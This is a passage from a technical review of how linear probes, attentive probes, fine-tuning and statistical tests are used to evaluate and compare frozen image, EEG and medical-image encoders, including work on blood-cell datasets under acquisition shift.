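| CHB-MIT, five rotations | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five rotations | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena with filtered signals, five rotations | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, rescaled input | +8.8 | +0.6 |

Tuning the probe raised unadapted BIOT's score on Siena from 51.3, almost exactly chance, to 73.6. The 9.2-point gain from adaptation was therefore a difference between two badly fitted probes. Adapting the encoder on random noise produced 7.6 of those points, so most of the gain can't have come from learning about EEG. The adaptation probably made the features easier for an undertrained probe to use. Two stronger versions of the adaptation gained about 21 points on Siena with the fixed recipe, but only 2.4 and 3.1 with tuned probes.

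Even the larger search didn't guarantee a good fit, since 85% of the selected settings lay at an edge of the search grid. As a check, Johny and Sankoorikal fitted logistic regression with a solver whose convergence they could verify, choosing the penalty from a range spanning six orders of magnitude. On Siena's raw features, the gain was 2.9 points, with an interval from −5.1 to 10.8. This is no evidence for the adaptation method, though a useful effect on that dataset remains possible.

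### One setting for every encoder, or a search for each?

Some benchmarks deliberately use the same probe settings throughout. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders on ten datasets of retinal photographs, using logistic regression with one L2 penalty and no standardisation. They wanted a common protocol that was practical at that scale, and warned that other settings might change close comparisons. Fixed settings take little compute, are easy to reproduce, and stop researchers from tuning their own encoder more carefully than the others.

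The same penalty affects encoders differently depending on the scale of their features. Multiplying an encoder's output by ten could change its rank without improving the encoder.

In the FOCUS results, two versions of RETFound, an encoder family for retinal images, had an AUROC of 0.50 on all ten datasets. This could be because their feature values were very small and the probe used a fixed regularisation penalty, or because of a fault in extracting the features. Tuning the penalty and standardising the features would help to distinguish these explanations. The cause affects how to interpret one of the main findings, that general-purpose image encoders (average AUROC 0.828) beat those trained on eye images (0.667). Without the two chance-level encoders, the second average would be about 0.73, reducing the gap from 0.16 to about 0.10.

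Lee and colleagues suggest another argument for fixed settings: a truly general representation should work with any reasonable probe, so sensitivity to the probe is itself a fault. Their own results weaken this argument. If a standard rescaling removes nearly all of the sensitivity, most of it came from scale, which any user can correct.

A probe with fixed hyperparameters shows how well the features work with one off-the-shelf classifier, which matters to someone who plans to use that classifier untuned. A tuned probe comes closer to measuring how much class information a linear classifier can extract from the features. When comparing encoders, it is usually fairest to run the same hyperparameter search for each one instead of giving them all the same setting, and to widen the search if the best values keep falling at the edges of its range.

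### Which layer the probe reads

The CBraMod error shows how much the result can depend on the layer. For the unadapted encoder on the original CHB-MIT split, using the encoder's output instead of the reconstruction layer raised AUROC by 15.2 points on average, and turning off dropout raised it by 11.4. Together, the two changes raised AUROC from 65.4 to 92.0, well above the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe had reported after adaptation.

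The choice of linear protocol can also reverse a ranking. Lowe and colleagues tested the same encoders on ImageNet with two such protocols. Their own uses the last layer, while the other, taken from earlier work on I-JEPA, can also join the outputs of the last four layers. On a large vision transformer, MAE beat another masked method, data2vec 2.0, by 75.5% to 72.7% under the first protocol but lost by 76.9% to 77.9% under the second. The protocols also differ in optimiser and training length, so the extra layers may not fully explain the reversal.

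The last layer does not always give the best result. An encoder that learns to fill in missing pixels has to turn its features back into image detail near the end, so information about object classes may be easiest to extract from a middle layer. A benchmark can allow for this by choosing the layer on validation data, with the same options for every encoder.

### Pooling, and probes that choose their patches

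A vision transformer often produces a *class token*, a vector that can gather information from the whole image, alongside its patch vectors. A linear probe usually takes either the class token or the average of the patch vectors as input. For DINO's small transformer, Lowe and colleagues measured linear-probe scores of 76.1% with the class token and 62.4% with the patch average. With kNN, the scores were 74.6% and 43.8%. DINO's training compares whole images through the class token, so we would expect that vector to summarize the image better.

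Neither option suits encoders trained to reconstruct masked patches. Their training objective scores the prediction for each hidden patch and doesn't require any single vector to summarise the image. Averaging also gives background patches the same weight as object patches, so a bird that covers 10 of 196 patches contributes only about 5% of the average. The class information may be much harder to read from the average than from those ten vectors.

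*Attentive probing* lets the probe learn which patches to weight. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions and proposes a compact one. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the patch vectors of an image. The probe learns several *query* vectors $u_j$, and query $j$ gives patch $i$ the weight

$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(u_j \cdot x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_j \cdot x_k)}$$

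It then forms the weighted average of the patches and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_j$:

$$y_j = W_j \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ji}\, x_i$$

An ordinary linear classifier takes all the concatenated $y_j$ as input. If a query is zero, every patch has weight $1/N$, which gives the plain average again.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The fine-tuning figures come from the encoders' original papers, which used different set-ups. The attentive probe has 32 queries.

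| Encoder | kNN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 |

MAE and SimMIM, which learn from masked patches, gained 7.9 and 13.6 points from attentive pooling, while DINO and BYOL, which learn to match whole images, gained less than a point, so MAE overtook BYOL. Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger attentive probe, which raised MAE from 67.2% to 76.0% and DINO from 77.5% to 77.7%. Pooling therefore explains part of MAE's low accuracy in linear tests, although even the attentive probe remains 8 points below fine-tuning.

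An attentive probe can still be simple by parameter count. For ViT-B and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear probe has 769,000 parameters. The attentive probe in the table has about 1.38 million, of which 590,000 are in the matrices $W_j$ and only 25,000 in the queries. A smaller version, whose output has 96 numbers instead of 768, has about 208,000 parameters. That is roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe, which it still beat on MAE with a score of 70.3%.

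Results with a single query are stronger evidence that the extra accuracy comes from the pooling. Replacing the plain average with one learned weighting raised MAE's accuracy from 66.7% to about 71.7% while adding only 768 parameters, too few to store much about the 1.3 million training images.

The same experiments show that even a linear probe's score can depend on how the probe is fitted. Putting a learned matrix between the average and the linear classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. A single linear step can express every rule that two in a row can, so the 1.3-point gain must come from the fitting.

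Attentive and linear probes differ in more than parameter count. An attentive probe receives 196 × 768, or about 150,000, numbers per image, while a linear probe receives 768. It also weights the patches differently for each image, so its rule is no longer linear. Some attentive probes are as large as a full transformer layer and include a nonlinear network. Such a probe needs its own comparison with an untrained encoder, because the linear probe's controls don't show how much the attentive probe can learn by itself. The linear score is still the relevant one for someone who plans to store a single vector per image, but an attentive score is a fairer measure of the encoder if the user will keep all the patches.

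### The number of labelled examples

Whitney and colleagues show the effect of dataset size with a *loss-data curve*, which plots a probe's held-out loss against the number of labelled examples used to fit it. If the curves of two encoders cross, which encoder is better depends on how many labelled examples the benchmark uses.

Their constructed case, described earlier, has such a crossing. It compares a string of random bits with a noisy copy of the string's label, which records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. Suppose the string has 20 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. The loss with the noisy copy can't fall below 0.47 bits, however many examples are used.

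With the raw string, each example is an equation about the secret positions. If strings had three bits, a probe could solve for those positions, and so determine all future labels, from three examples. If 001 has an odd count of 1s in the secret positions, the third position is secret. If 011 has an even count, the second must be secret too, to cancel the third. If 110 has an odd count, the first can't be secret, because the second already makes the count odd.

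For 20-bit strings, a probe that solves these equations has an average loss of 0.61 bits after 19 random examples, 0.39 after 20 and 0.06 after 23. The noisy copy therefore scores better than the raw string up to 19 examples and worse from 20 onwards. With logistic regression as the probe and at least two secret positions, the noisy copy scores better at every training-set size.

Several common measures correspond to different parts of the loss-data curve.

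- *Validation loss* is the height of the curve at the available number of examples. Validation accuracy is the same kind of reading, on a different scale.
- *Description length*, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed for probes in 2020, is roughly the area under the curve up to that number. It is the cost in bits of sending the labels to somebody who already has the features. The sender encodes each label using a probe fitted to the labels already sent, so a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly costs little. In practice, the sender refits the probe only after each block of labels.
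- *Epsilon sample complexity*, one of two measures that Whitney and colleagues propose, is the number of examples at which the curve first falls to a chosen loss ε.
- *Surplus description length*, their other measure, is the area between the curve and the level ε.

These measures can give different rankings from the same curves. In the 20-bit case, the raw string has a description length of 20 bits, because 20 labels supply new equations at one bit each and the rest follow from those and add nothing. The noisy copy needs 0.47 bits for every label, so its total passes 20 bits at the 43rd example. Between 20 and 42 examples, the raw string has the lower validation loss, but the noisy copy has the shorter description length.

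Sample complexity depends on ε but not on the size of the dataset, provided the dataset is large enough. If ε is 0.5 bits, the noisy copy succeeds at once and the raw string needs 20 examples. If ε is 0.1, the noisy copy never succeeds and the raw string needs 23. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs, or choosing it to suit the application.

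Crossings also occur with real data. Whitney and colleagues used small neural networks as probes to classify handwritten digits from three representations. The losses are in nats.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

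The autoencoder, trained to compress and reconstruct the digits, fell from first to last as the number of examples grew. With 60 examples, no representation reached a loss of 0.1, so sample complexity would give no ranking, while validation loss would still rank the autoencoder first.

The best layer can also change with the number of examples. When Whitney and colleagues tagged parts of speech with features from ELMo, the lowest layer gave the shortest description length with 461 examples, and the middle layer did with about 475,000. A benchmark should therefore report results at several dataset sizes, or at least at the size its users expect to have.

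### Random variation

Even with every setting fixed, the score depends on which test inputs were sampled. An accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.85 points with 10,000 test inputs and about ±2.7 points with 1,000.

When two encoders classify the same test inputs, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals. *McNemar's test* uses only the inputs on which exactly one probe is right. If the first probe alone is right on $b$ inputs and the second alone on $c$, the test statistic is

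$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 test inputs, $b = 60$ and $c = 40$ give 4.0, which is just significant. With $b = 160$ and $c = 140$, the difference is again 2 points but the statistic is only 1.3. The more often two probes disagree, the more examples it takes to tell which is better.

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$ in accuracy between two probes requires roughly $7.85\,q/\delta^2$ test inputs, where $q$ is the share of inputs on which exactly one probe is right.

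| True difference | Test inputs if q is 10% | Test inputs if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 900 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,900 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 points | 31,000 | 63,000 |

CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000 images can therefore reliably detect a difference of one point between fairly similar encoders, but not half a point.

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used simulation to estimate how much data is needed to detect a difference between two representations. Logistic regression classified sentences as past or present tense, using sentence vectors from BERT or from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. BERT did better, but 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect the difference reliably, while 4,096 were enough. Only 256 were needed to detect the gap of about 13 points between BERT and a deliberately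 damaged copy.

Zhu and colleagues also derived training-set sizes from a theoretical bound. For BERT and GloVe, the recommended size ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot data. About 16,000 had been enough in the experiment, so the simulation is the more useful guide.

These tests hold the fitted probes fixed. To see how much the training sample matters, Restrepo and colleagues refitted every probe on ten random resamples of its training data. Each encoder's mean change in AUROC across datasets was between −0.012 and +0.004. Variation of this size could reverse a lead of 0.01 but would not change the broad rankings.

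The calculations also assume that test inputs are independent, which is often false in medicine. The original CHB-MIT test set had 16,964 recording windows but only two patients, and pretrained BIOT scored 41.2 on one patient and 64.0 on the other. Adapting the model from random weights beat adapting it from pretrained ones by 35.8 points on that split, but did 2.8 points worse over five rotations of patients.

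Results from different rotations are not independent, because their training sets overlap. Johny and Sankoorikal used a standard correction for this. The ordinary 95% interval for BIOT's tuned gain of 1.7 points on Siena was 0.1 to 3.3, but the corrected interval was −1.0 to 4.4, which includes zero.

The bias from choosing settings on the test data can be small if the test set is large. Lowe and colleagues choose the best of 25 settings using the same 50,000 ImageNet images on which they report its accuracy. Even if all 25 settings were equally good and their errors independent, this would inflate a 75% accuracy by only about 0.4 points. With 1,000 test images, it would inflate it by 2.7 points.

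A comparison of training methods, rather than finished encoders, must also account for randomness in encoder training. Lowe and colleagues trained small transformers three times with each of three methods. The standard deviation of linear accuracy on the patch average was 0.2 points for MAE, 0.6 for their own method and 2.9 for I-JEPA, so two I-JEPA runs could easily differ by 4 points. Reproducing a method can introduce larger gaps. Their large I-JEPA encoders scored about 70% under I-JEPA's own test protocol, while the original paper reports 77.5%. A larger encoder released by I-JEPA's creators scored 79.1% on the same test, close to the published 79.3%, so the gap must have come from training the encoder, not from the probe.

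## Does a high score predict how useful the representation will be elsewhere?

A score describes one encoder with one classifier on one dataset, but people usually consult it to choose an encoder for something else. They may want to:

- fit a new probe to the frozen features on another dataset, for example to sort bird species after a benchmark on everyday objects;
- fine-tune the encoder on a new task;
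- keep a probe they have already fitted and apply it under new conditions, such as images from another hospital's microscope.

Papers often blur the difference between fitting a new probe on a new dataset and applying an old probe to new data, because "out-of-domain" can mean either. An encoder can do well at one and badly at the other.

### A new probe on another dataset

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested 26 self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet. They measured each encoder's ImageNet accuracy under five protocols: a linear probe, kNN, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then ran linear probes, kNN and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets. Some of these have new categories, such as bird species, or plants and animals labelled by family, genus or species. Others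 show ImageNet's categories in different visual styles.

After feature normalisation, the linear probe and kNN rankings of encoders on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.99. The ImageNet linear probe also best predicted rankings on the other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85, just ahead of kNN at 0.84. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 means that two randomly chosen encoders rank in the same order on ImageNet and another dataset about 83% of the time.

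The type of change, new categories or a new visual style, mattered more than how finely a dataset divides its classes. On datasets with new categories, ImageNet kNN and linear scores predicted the kNN ranking with correlations of 0.96 and 0.95, compared with 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet. All protocols were less predictive when the visual style changed.

These predictions are about how encoders will rank, not how accurate they will be. On bird species, for example, accuracy could be far below its ImageNet level while the encoders ranked in much the same order. Someone who needs 90% accuracy on a new task can't tell from an ImageNet score whether any of the encoders will reach it.

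The encoders in this 2024 comparison were ResNet-50s and ViT-Bs trained only on ImageNet, whereas many newer encoders are trained on much larger collections. Marks and colleagues also tested only classification, not object detection, segmentation or depth estimation. Work from 2026 shows that probe scores can be a poor guide to performance on tasks other than classification.

### Performance after fine-tuning

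Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning can change the features, so its accuracy also depends on how good a starting point the encoder's weights are. For example, if the features form an XOR pattern, training the earlier layers may make the classes linearly decodable.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) are the best-known case of a model's ranking changing between probing and fine-tuning. In the *Attention, Please!* comparison, MAE trailed DINO with both linear and attentive probes but overtook it after fine-tuning. The usual explanation is that MAE's features are informative but hard for a linear classifier to use.

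Marks and colleagues argue that the architecture explains most of the difference. Vision transformers had higher fine-tuning accuracy than other encoders with similar linear scores, and nearly all reconstruction-based methods use them. The transformer versions of DINO and MoCo-v3, which don't reconstruct images, also gained more from fine-tuning than the ResNet versions.

Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though. The MAE and DINO encoders in *Attention, Please!* are both ViT-Bs, yet fine-tuning added 15.9 points to MAE's linear score and 5.5 to DINO's. Differences in how the encoders were fine-tuned seem unlikely to account for the whole ten-point gap.

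In Marks and colleagues' tests, accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels was the best predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning on other datasets. Surprisingly, full fine-tuning on ImageNet predicted this less well than either probe. One likely reason is that the other datasets are smaller than ImageNet and so allow fewer training steps, as the 10% version does. Encoders with badly scaled features do poorly in such short runs unless a normalisation step corrects the scale. Several encoders also had almost the same accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet but clearly different accuracy after fine-tuning on other datasets.

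A low probe score can understate how well an encoder will perform after fine-tuning. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect abnormal kidneys in CT scans. They fitted logistic regression to frozen features from five depths of each encoder. The best probe used the fourth depth of SuPreM, an encoder trained to outline abdominal organs, and had an AUROC of 0.605. A fine-tuned SuPreM model reached 0.840.

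That comparison overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the 0.840 model also received a map of the kidneys and suspected lesions as input. Fine-tuning on the cropped scan alone reached about 0.71. Pooling may also have lowered the probe's score, because the median lesion was only 1.2 cm across and averaging features over the whole volume would dilute the lesion's signal.

The encoder with the highest probe score, SuPreM, nevertheless also did best after fine-tuning. At their best depths, VoCo, a self-supervised encoder trained on far more scans, scored 0.556 on the probe and an untrained encoder scored 0.544. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all three in a model that also predicted individual lesions, the AUROC was 0.768 for SuPreM, 0.532 for VoCo and 0.541 for the untrained encoder. VoCo and the untrained encoder changed order, but the difference between them was well within the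 variation across training runs.

*When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) reports a similar success on a harder task, writing radiology reports from CT scans. Probe scores predicted how the encoders would rank after report-writing training. This ranking was consistent across four language models when measured by CE-F1, which checks a report's clinical findings. Other measures agreed less well. With one language model, the probe's rank correlation with GREEN, another measure, was only 0.20, partly because the reports contained conversational introductions that GREEN scored unstably. Telling the model to write only the report raised the correlation to 0.50. A weak correlation can therefore result from a noisy measure of the later task as well as from a poor probe.

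In other cases, a better probe score brings no benefit. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image encoder for different lengths of time, then trained each version further together with a language model. Longer initial training raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%. But the combined model answered questions about images best after the shortest initial training, and an encoder that started from random weights did equally well. The later training, which was the same for every version, may have replaced much of what the encoder had learned. The questions also test skills that ImageNet classification doesn't require, such as reading text and charts.

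*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) finds almost no relation between encoders' ImageNet accuracy and their performance in robot control, with a rank correlation of 0.20 for one robot model. This is weak evidence because it rests on four encoders, whose ImageNet scores come from different protocols. With four encoders, even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24.

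Probes can also help predict which kinds of knowledge a model will generalise well on after fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compared 17 relations, or kinds of fact, in each of ten language models. The more linear a relation was before fine-tuning, the better the model generalised on it afterwards, with an average correlation of about 0.87. This supports the idea that linear structure makes later learning easier, but it doesn't establish that the same measure would rank different models, because the comparison was between relations within each model.

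### When fine-tuning does worse than a probe

Fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on data like the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that the linear probe often does better when the test data differ from the training data. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. They kept the same classes and didn't refit the classifier. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six training datasets and ten changed test sets.

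| Method | Same conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning from it | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe did better on eight of the ten changed test sets. Its lead was 18 to 24 points on three of them and 2 to 6 points on the other five. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to reproduce the original data as closely as possible.

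Kumar and colleagues attribute this to *feature distortion*. Fine-tuning changes the features mainly for inputs like those in the training data. The classifier adapts to these changes, but the features of other inputs have not changed in the same way.

A small regression example shows how this happens. Suppose the right output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The encoder produces one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the prediction is this feature times a weight $v$, which starts at 0. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0.

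- A linear probe can only change $v$. It learns $v = 2$ and predicts $2x_1 + 2x_2$, which is right for all inputs.
- Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v\,b_1 = 2$. It can't change $b_2$, because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. With very small gradient steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The prediction is now $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

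Starting fine-tuning from the fitted probe avoids the problem here because $v$ is already 2, leaving no error to correct. In the experiments, this two-step method had the best average under both conditions.

The explanation assumes good features and a large change in conditions. Fine-tuning can still do better under changed conditions when the original features are poor, as Kumar and colleagues found after replacing one self-supervised encoder with an older version. The experiments show that high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee reliability. But they compare ways of using the same encoder, so they don't show that the encoder with the highest probe score will be the most reliable.

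### Blood cells under a different microscope

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested this with 15 frozen encoders. The task was to sort images of white blood cells into five types. They fitted logistic regression to 70% of the images in the Acevedo dataset and tested it on the other 30%. They then applied the same probe, without refitting, to three datasets from other laboratories with different equipment. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the encoders.

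| Encoder | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S (blood cells) | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| Lunit-DINO (tissue) | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon (tissue) | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B (general images) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |

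All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34 to 72% on the other datasets, though the individual scores show drops from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 encoder on Raabin. DinoBloom-L led on Acevedo and Matek but came tenth on MLL23, which Sharma and Tapadiva classify as the most shifted dataset. Choosing the encoder with the highest Acevedo score would therefore have given the best available result on Matek, but a score 0.06 below the best on Raabin and 0.15 below the best on MLL23.

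Image resolution explains part of DinoBloom-L's fall. The benchmark used 224-pixel images for every encoder, while DinoBloom's default is 518. On a smaller sample of MLL23, the higher resolution raised DinoBloom-L from 0.559 to 0.628. That gave it a middle rank, still behind RedDino at 0.646 and DinoBloom-S at 0.698.

The result doesn't depend on fitting the probe on Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva fitted a linear probe on each of the four datasets in turn and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 pairs. The median rank correlation between the original and new scores was 0.45, so two encoders picked at random would keep their order only about 65% of the time. The leading encoder lost first place in 8 of the 12 pairs. With 1-NN, the median correlation was 0.65, or about 73% of encoder pairs in the same order. But from Acevedo to Raabin, the 1-NN correlation was 0.34, lower than the linear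 probe's 0.43.

Testing a probe on its original dataset won't reveal whether it relies on signs of a particular microscope. When Sharma and Tapadiva trained a linear classifier to identify the source dataset from the features, it was right 99.7% of the time on average, even with equal numbers of each cell type. They then removed the three directions in the features that best separated the datasets and refitted the cell-type probe. Average macro-F1 on the other datasets rose by 0.063 while the score on the original dataset didn't change, so the probe had been using information that caused errors only on the other datasets.

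The probes also became overconfident. Their *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.004 on Acevedo and 0.35 on the other datasets. Adjusting the confidence with more Acevedo images hardly helped, but using 32 labelled images from the new dataset reduced the error to about 0.09. Even if the published score is high, a laboratory that wants usable probabilities therefore needs a few labelled images of its own.

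### Why a near-perfect score stops ranking encoders

The Acevedo scores are *saturated*, meaning nearly every encoder is close to the maximum. DinoBloom-S, Lunit-DINO and Phikon all scored 0.995, but their MLL23 scores ranged from 0.671 down to 0.410, a difference that their Acevedo scores could not have predicted.

Ten of the 15 encoders scored between 0.991 and 0.997. The test set has about 3,090 images, so if macro-F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, the best and worst of these ten differ by about 19 correctly classified images. A few ambiguous or mislabelled cells could change their order. The images also lacked consistent patient identifiers, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and test sets, which may have raised every score.

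Measurement error affects a ranking more as the true differences shrink. Suppose each score is an encoder's true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_E$ across encoders. The correlation between the scores and some later result is then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

If the error is 0.2 points and true quality varies by 5 points, the factor is 0.999. If true quality varies by only 0.2 points, the factor is 0.71, and a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.64. Rescaling scores near the ceiling spreads them out, but it also increases the errors.

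Scores that are close together cause the same problem even when they are well below the maximum. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, ranked 11 models on 13 tasks, once with a linear probe and once with a small neural network. The overall correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.96, but on one task it was negative. The models' scores on that task were so close that noise determined most of the order.

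Saturation may also explain some of 1-NN's advantage on blood cells. 1-NN averaged 0.943 on Acevedo, which leaves more room for encoders to differ than the linear probe's 0.990. But when Sharma and Tapadiva used a much stronger penalty, the linear probe's average fell to 0.967 and its ranking predicted MLL23 no better, with a correlation of 0.22 compared with 0.27 before. So how the classifier uses the features matters too, not just how spread out its scores are.

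Some researchers try to separate reliability from ordinary accuracy by measuring *effective robustness*. They plot many models' scores under changed conditions against their original scores, fit a line, and check whether a model lies above it. When the original scores are saturated, they are nearly the same for all models, so the data barely determine the line's slope. Sharma and Tapadiva found that in this case the measure mostly reproduced the ranking on the new dataset.

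### When the encoder has already seen the test data

DinoBloom's training data included Matek, Raabin and, as Sharma and Tapadiva worked out, MLL23. Of the four datasets, only Acevedo, the home dataset, was new to the encoder. The three apparently new datasets were new to the probe, but the encoder had already been trained on their images.

To measure how much such exposure can matter, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general image encoder on Matek, MLL23 or Raabin, then fitted a fresh probe on Acevedo. On each of the three datasets, the version fine-tuned on that dataset gained 0.06 to 0.13 more macro-F1 than the average of the versions fine-tuned on the other two. This probably overstates the effect of ordinary exposure, because the fine-tuning used cell-type labels, which self-supervised training doesn't use.

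A high score on a changed dataset is hard to interpret when the encoder has already been exposed to the new equipment, since it may cope with new equipment in general or only with equipment it has seen. DinoBloom-L's first place on Matek could reflect either. Its tenth place on MLL23 is harder to explain by exposure, which should have helped it. DinoBloom also came first on Acevedo when the probe was trained on another dataset. This is evidence against a simple advantage from exposure, but Acevedo is also an easier dataset, and the four datasets can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

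Exposure distorts a comparison most when it differs between encoders. All 26 encoders in Marks and colleagues' study had trained on ImageNet, so none had a special advantage there. Encoders trained on images from across the web are harder to compare fairly, because their training data may include a public test set without any record of it. The safest test for a laboratory is a labelled sample of its own recent images, provided no encoder has trained on them.

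## Why does the same accuracy mean different things on different datasets?

Much of the difference in difficulty between datasets is unrelated to the encoder. A score of 0.90 would be the worst result on the Acevedo blood cells, where linear probes on 15 encoders all scored between 0.98 and 0.997. The same score would be remarkable on ImageNet, where a linear probe on DINO's ViT-B scores about 0.77.

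### What makes a dataset hard

The most visible difference is the number of classes. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, worked out how accuracy changes with this number if the classes are a random sample from a larger population. Their classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. For a given test input, let $U$ be the share of rival classes in the population that would score below the right one. With $k$ classes, the classifier is right only if all $k-1$ rivals score lower, so the expected accuracy is

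$$A_k = \mathbb E\bigl[U^{k-1}\bigr]$$

If $U$ is 0.99 for every input, accuracy is 99% with two classes, 91% with ten and 37% with a hundred. But if $U$ is 1 for 98% of inputs and 0.5 for the rest, accuracy is also 99% with two classes and still 98% with a hundred. So no fixed formula can convert a two-class accuracy into a hundred-class one. The result also assumes that the classifier learns each class's score from that class's examples alone. Nearest-centroid classification does this, but logistic regression and kNN don't.

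The similarity of the classes can matter more than their number. Renggli and colleagues list the lowest error known at the time as 6.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 27.8% on a set of Yelp reviews with only five, even though the Yelp set has ten times as many training examples. The Yelp classes are star ratings, and a four-star review can read much like a five-star one. Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, found that tasks in a popular benchmark for learning from few examples mostly combined very dissimilar classes, and that tasks with more similar classes were harder.

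Class imbalance raises the chance level, sometimes above the accuracy of a useful classifier. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) constructs a screening test with 100 positive cases among 10,000. A rule that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate, while a model that detects most of the positive cases is 94.9% accurate.

The number of training examples per class also varies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, or 5,000 per class in the first and 500 in the second, so CIFAR-100 is harder both because it has more classes and because it has fewer examples of each. Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes*, tried to isolate the effect of having few examples, using frozen features from encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. They trained a small autoencoder on the vectors of each class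 and measured how well it reconstructed each vector. Their difficulty score is the reconstruction error from a vector's own class divided by the lowest error from any other class, averaged over the dataset. They repeated this with increasing numbers of examples per class and extrapolated the score to unlimited data. The difference between the actual and extrapolated scores estimates the effect of having few examples, and the remaining difficulty comes from ambiguous classes and complicated boundaries.

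Accuracy also depends on how closely a dataset resembles the encoder's training data, so the same dataset can be easier for one encoder than for another. *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020) found that classes are easier to learn from few examples if they resemble those used in pretraining. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, birds should therefore be easier to classify than traffic signs or aircraft, which *Few and Fewer* (2024) describes as further from ImageNet. But similarity may also lower accuracy. *Few and Fewer* suggests that ImageNet's single "airliner" class could teach an encoder to give all airliners nearly the same vector, which would make aircraft models harder to tell apart.

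### Label errors and the ceiling they set

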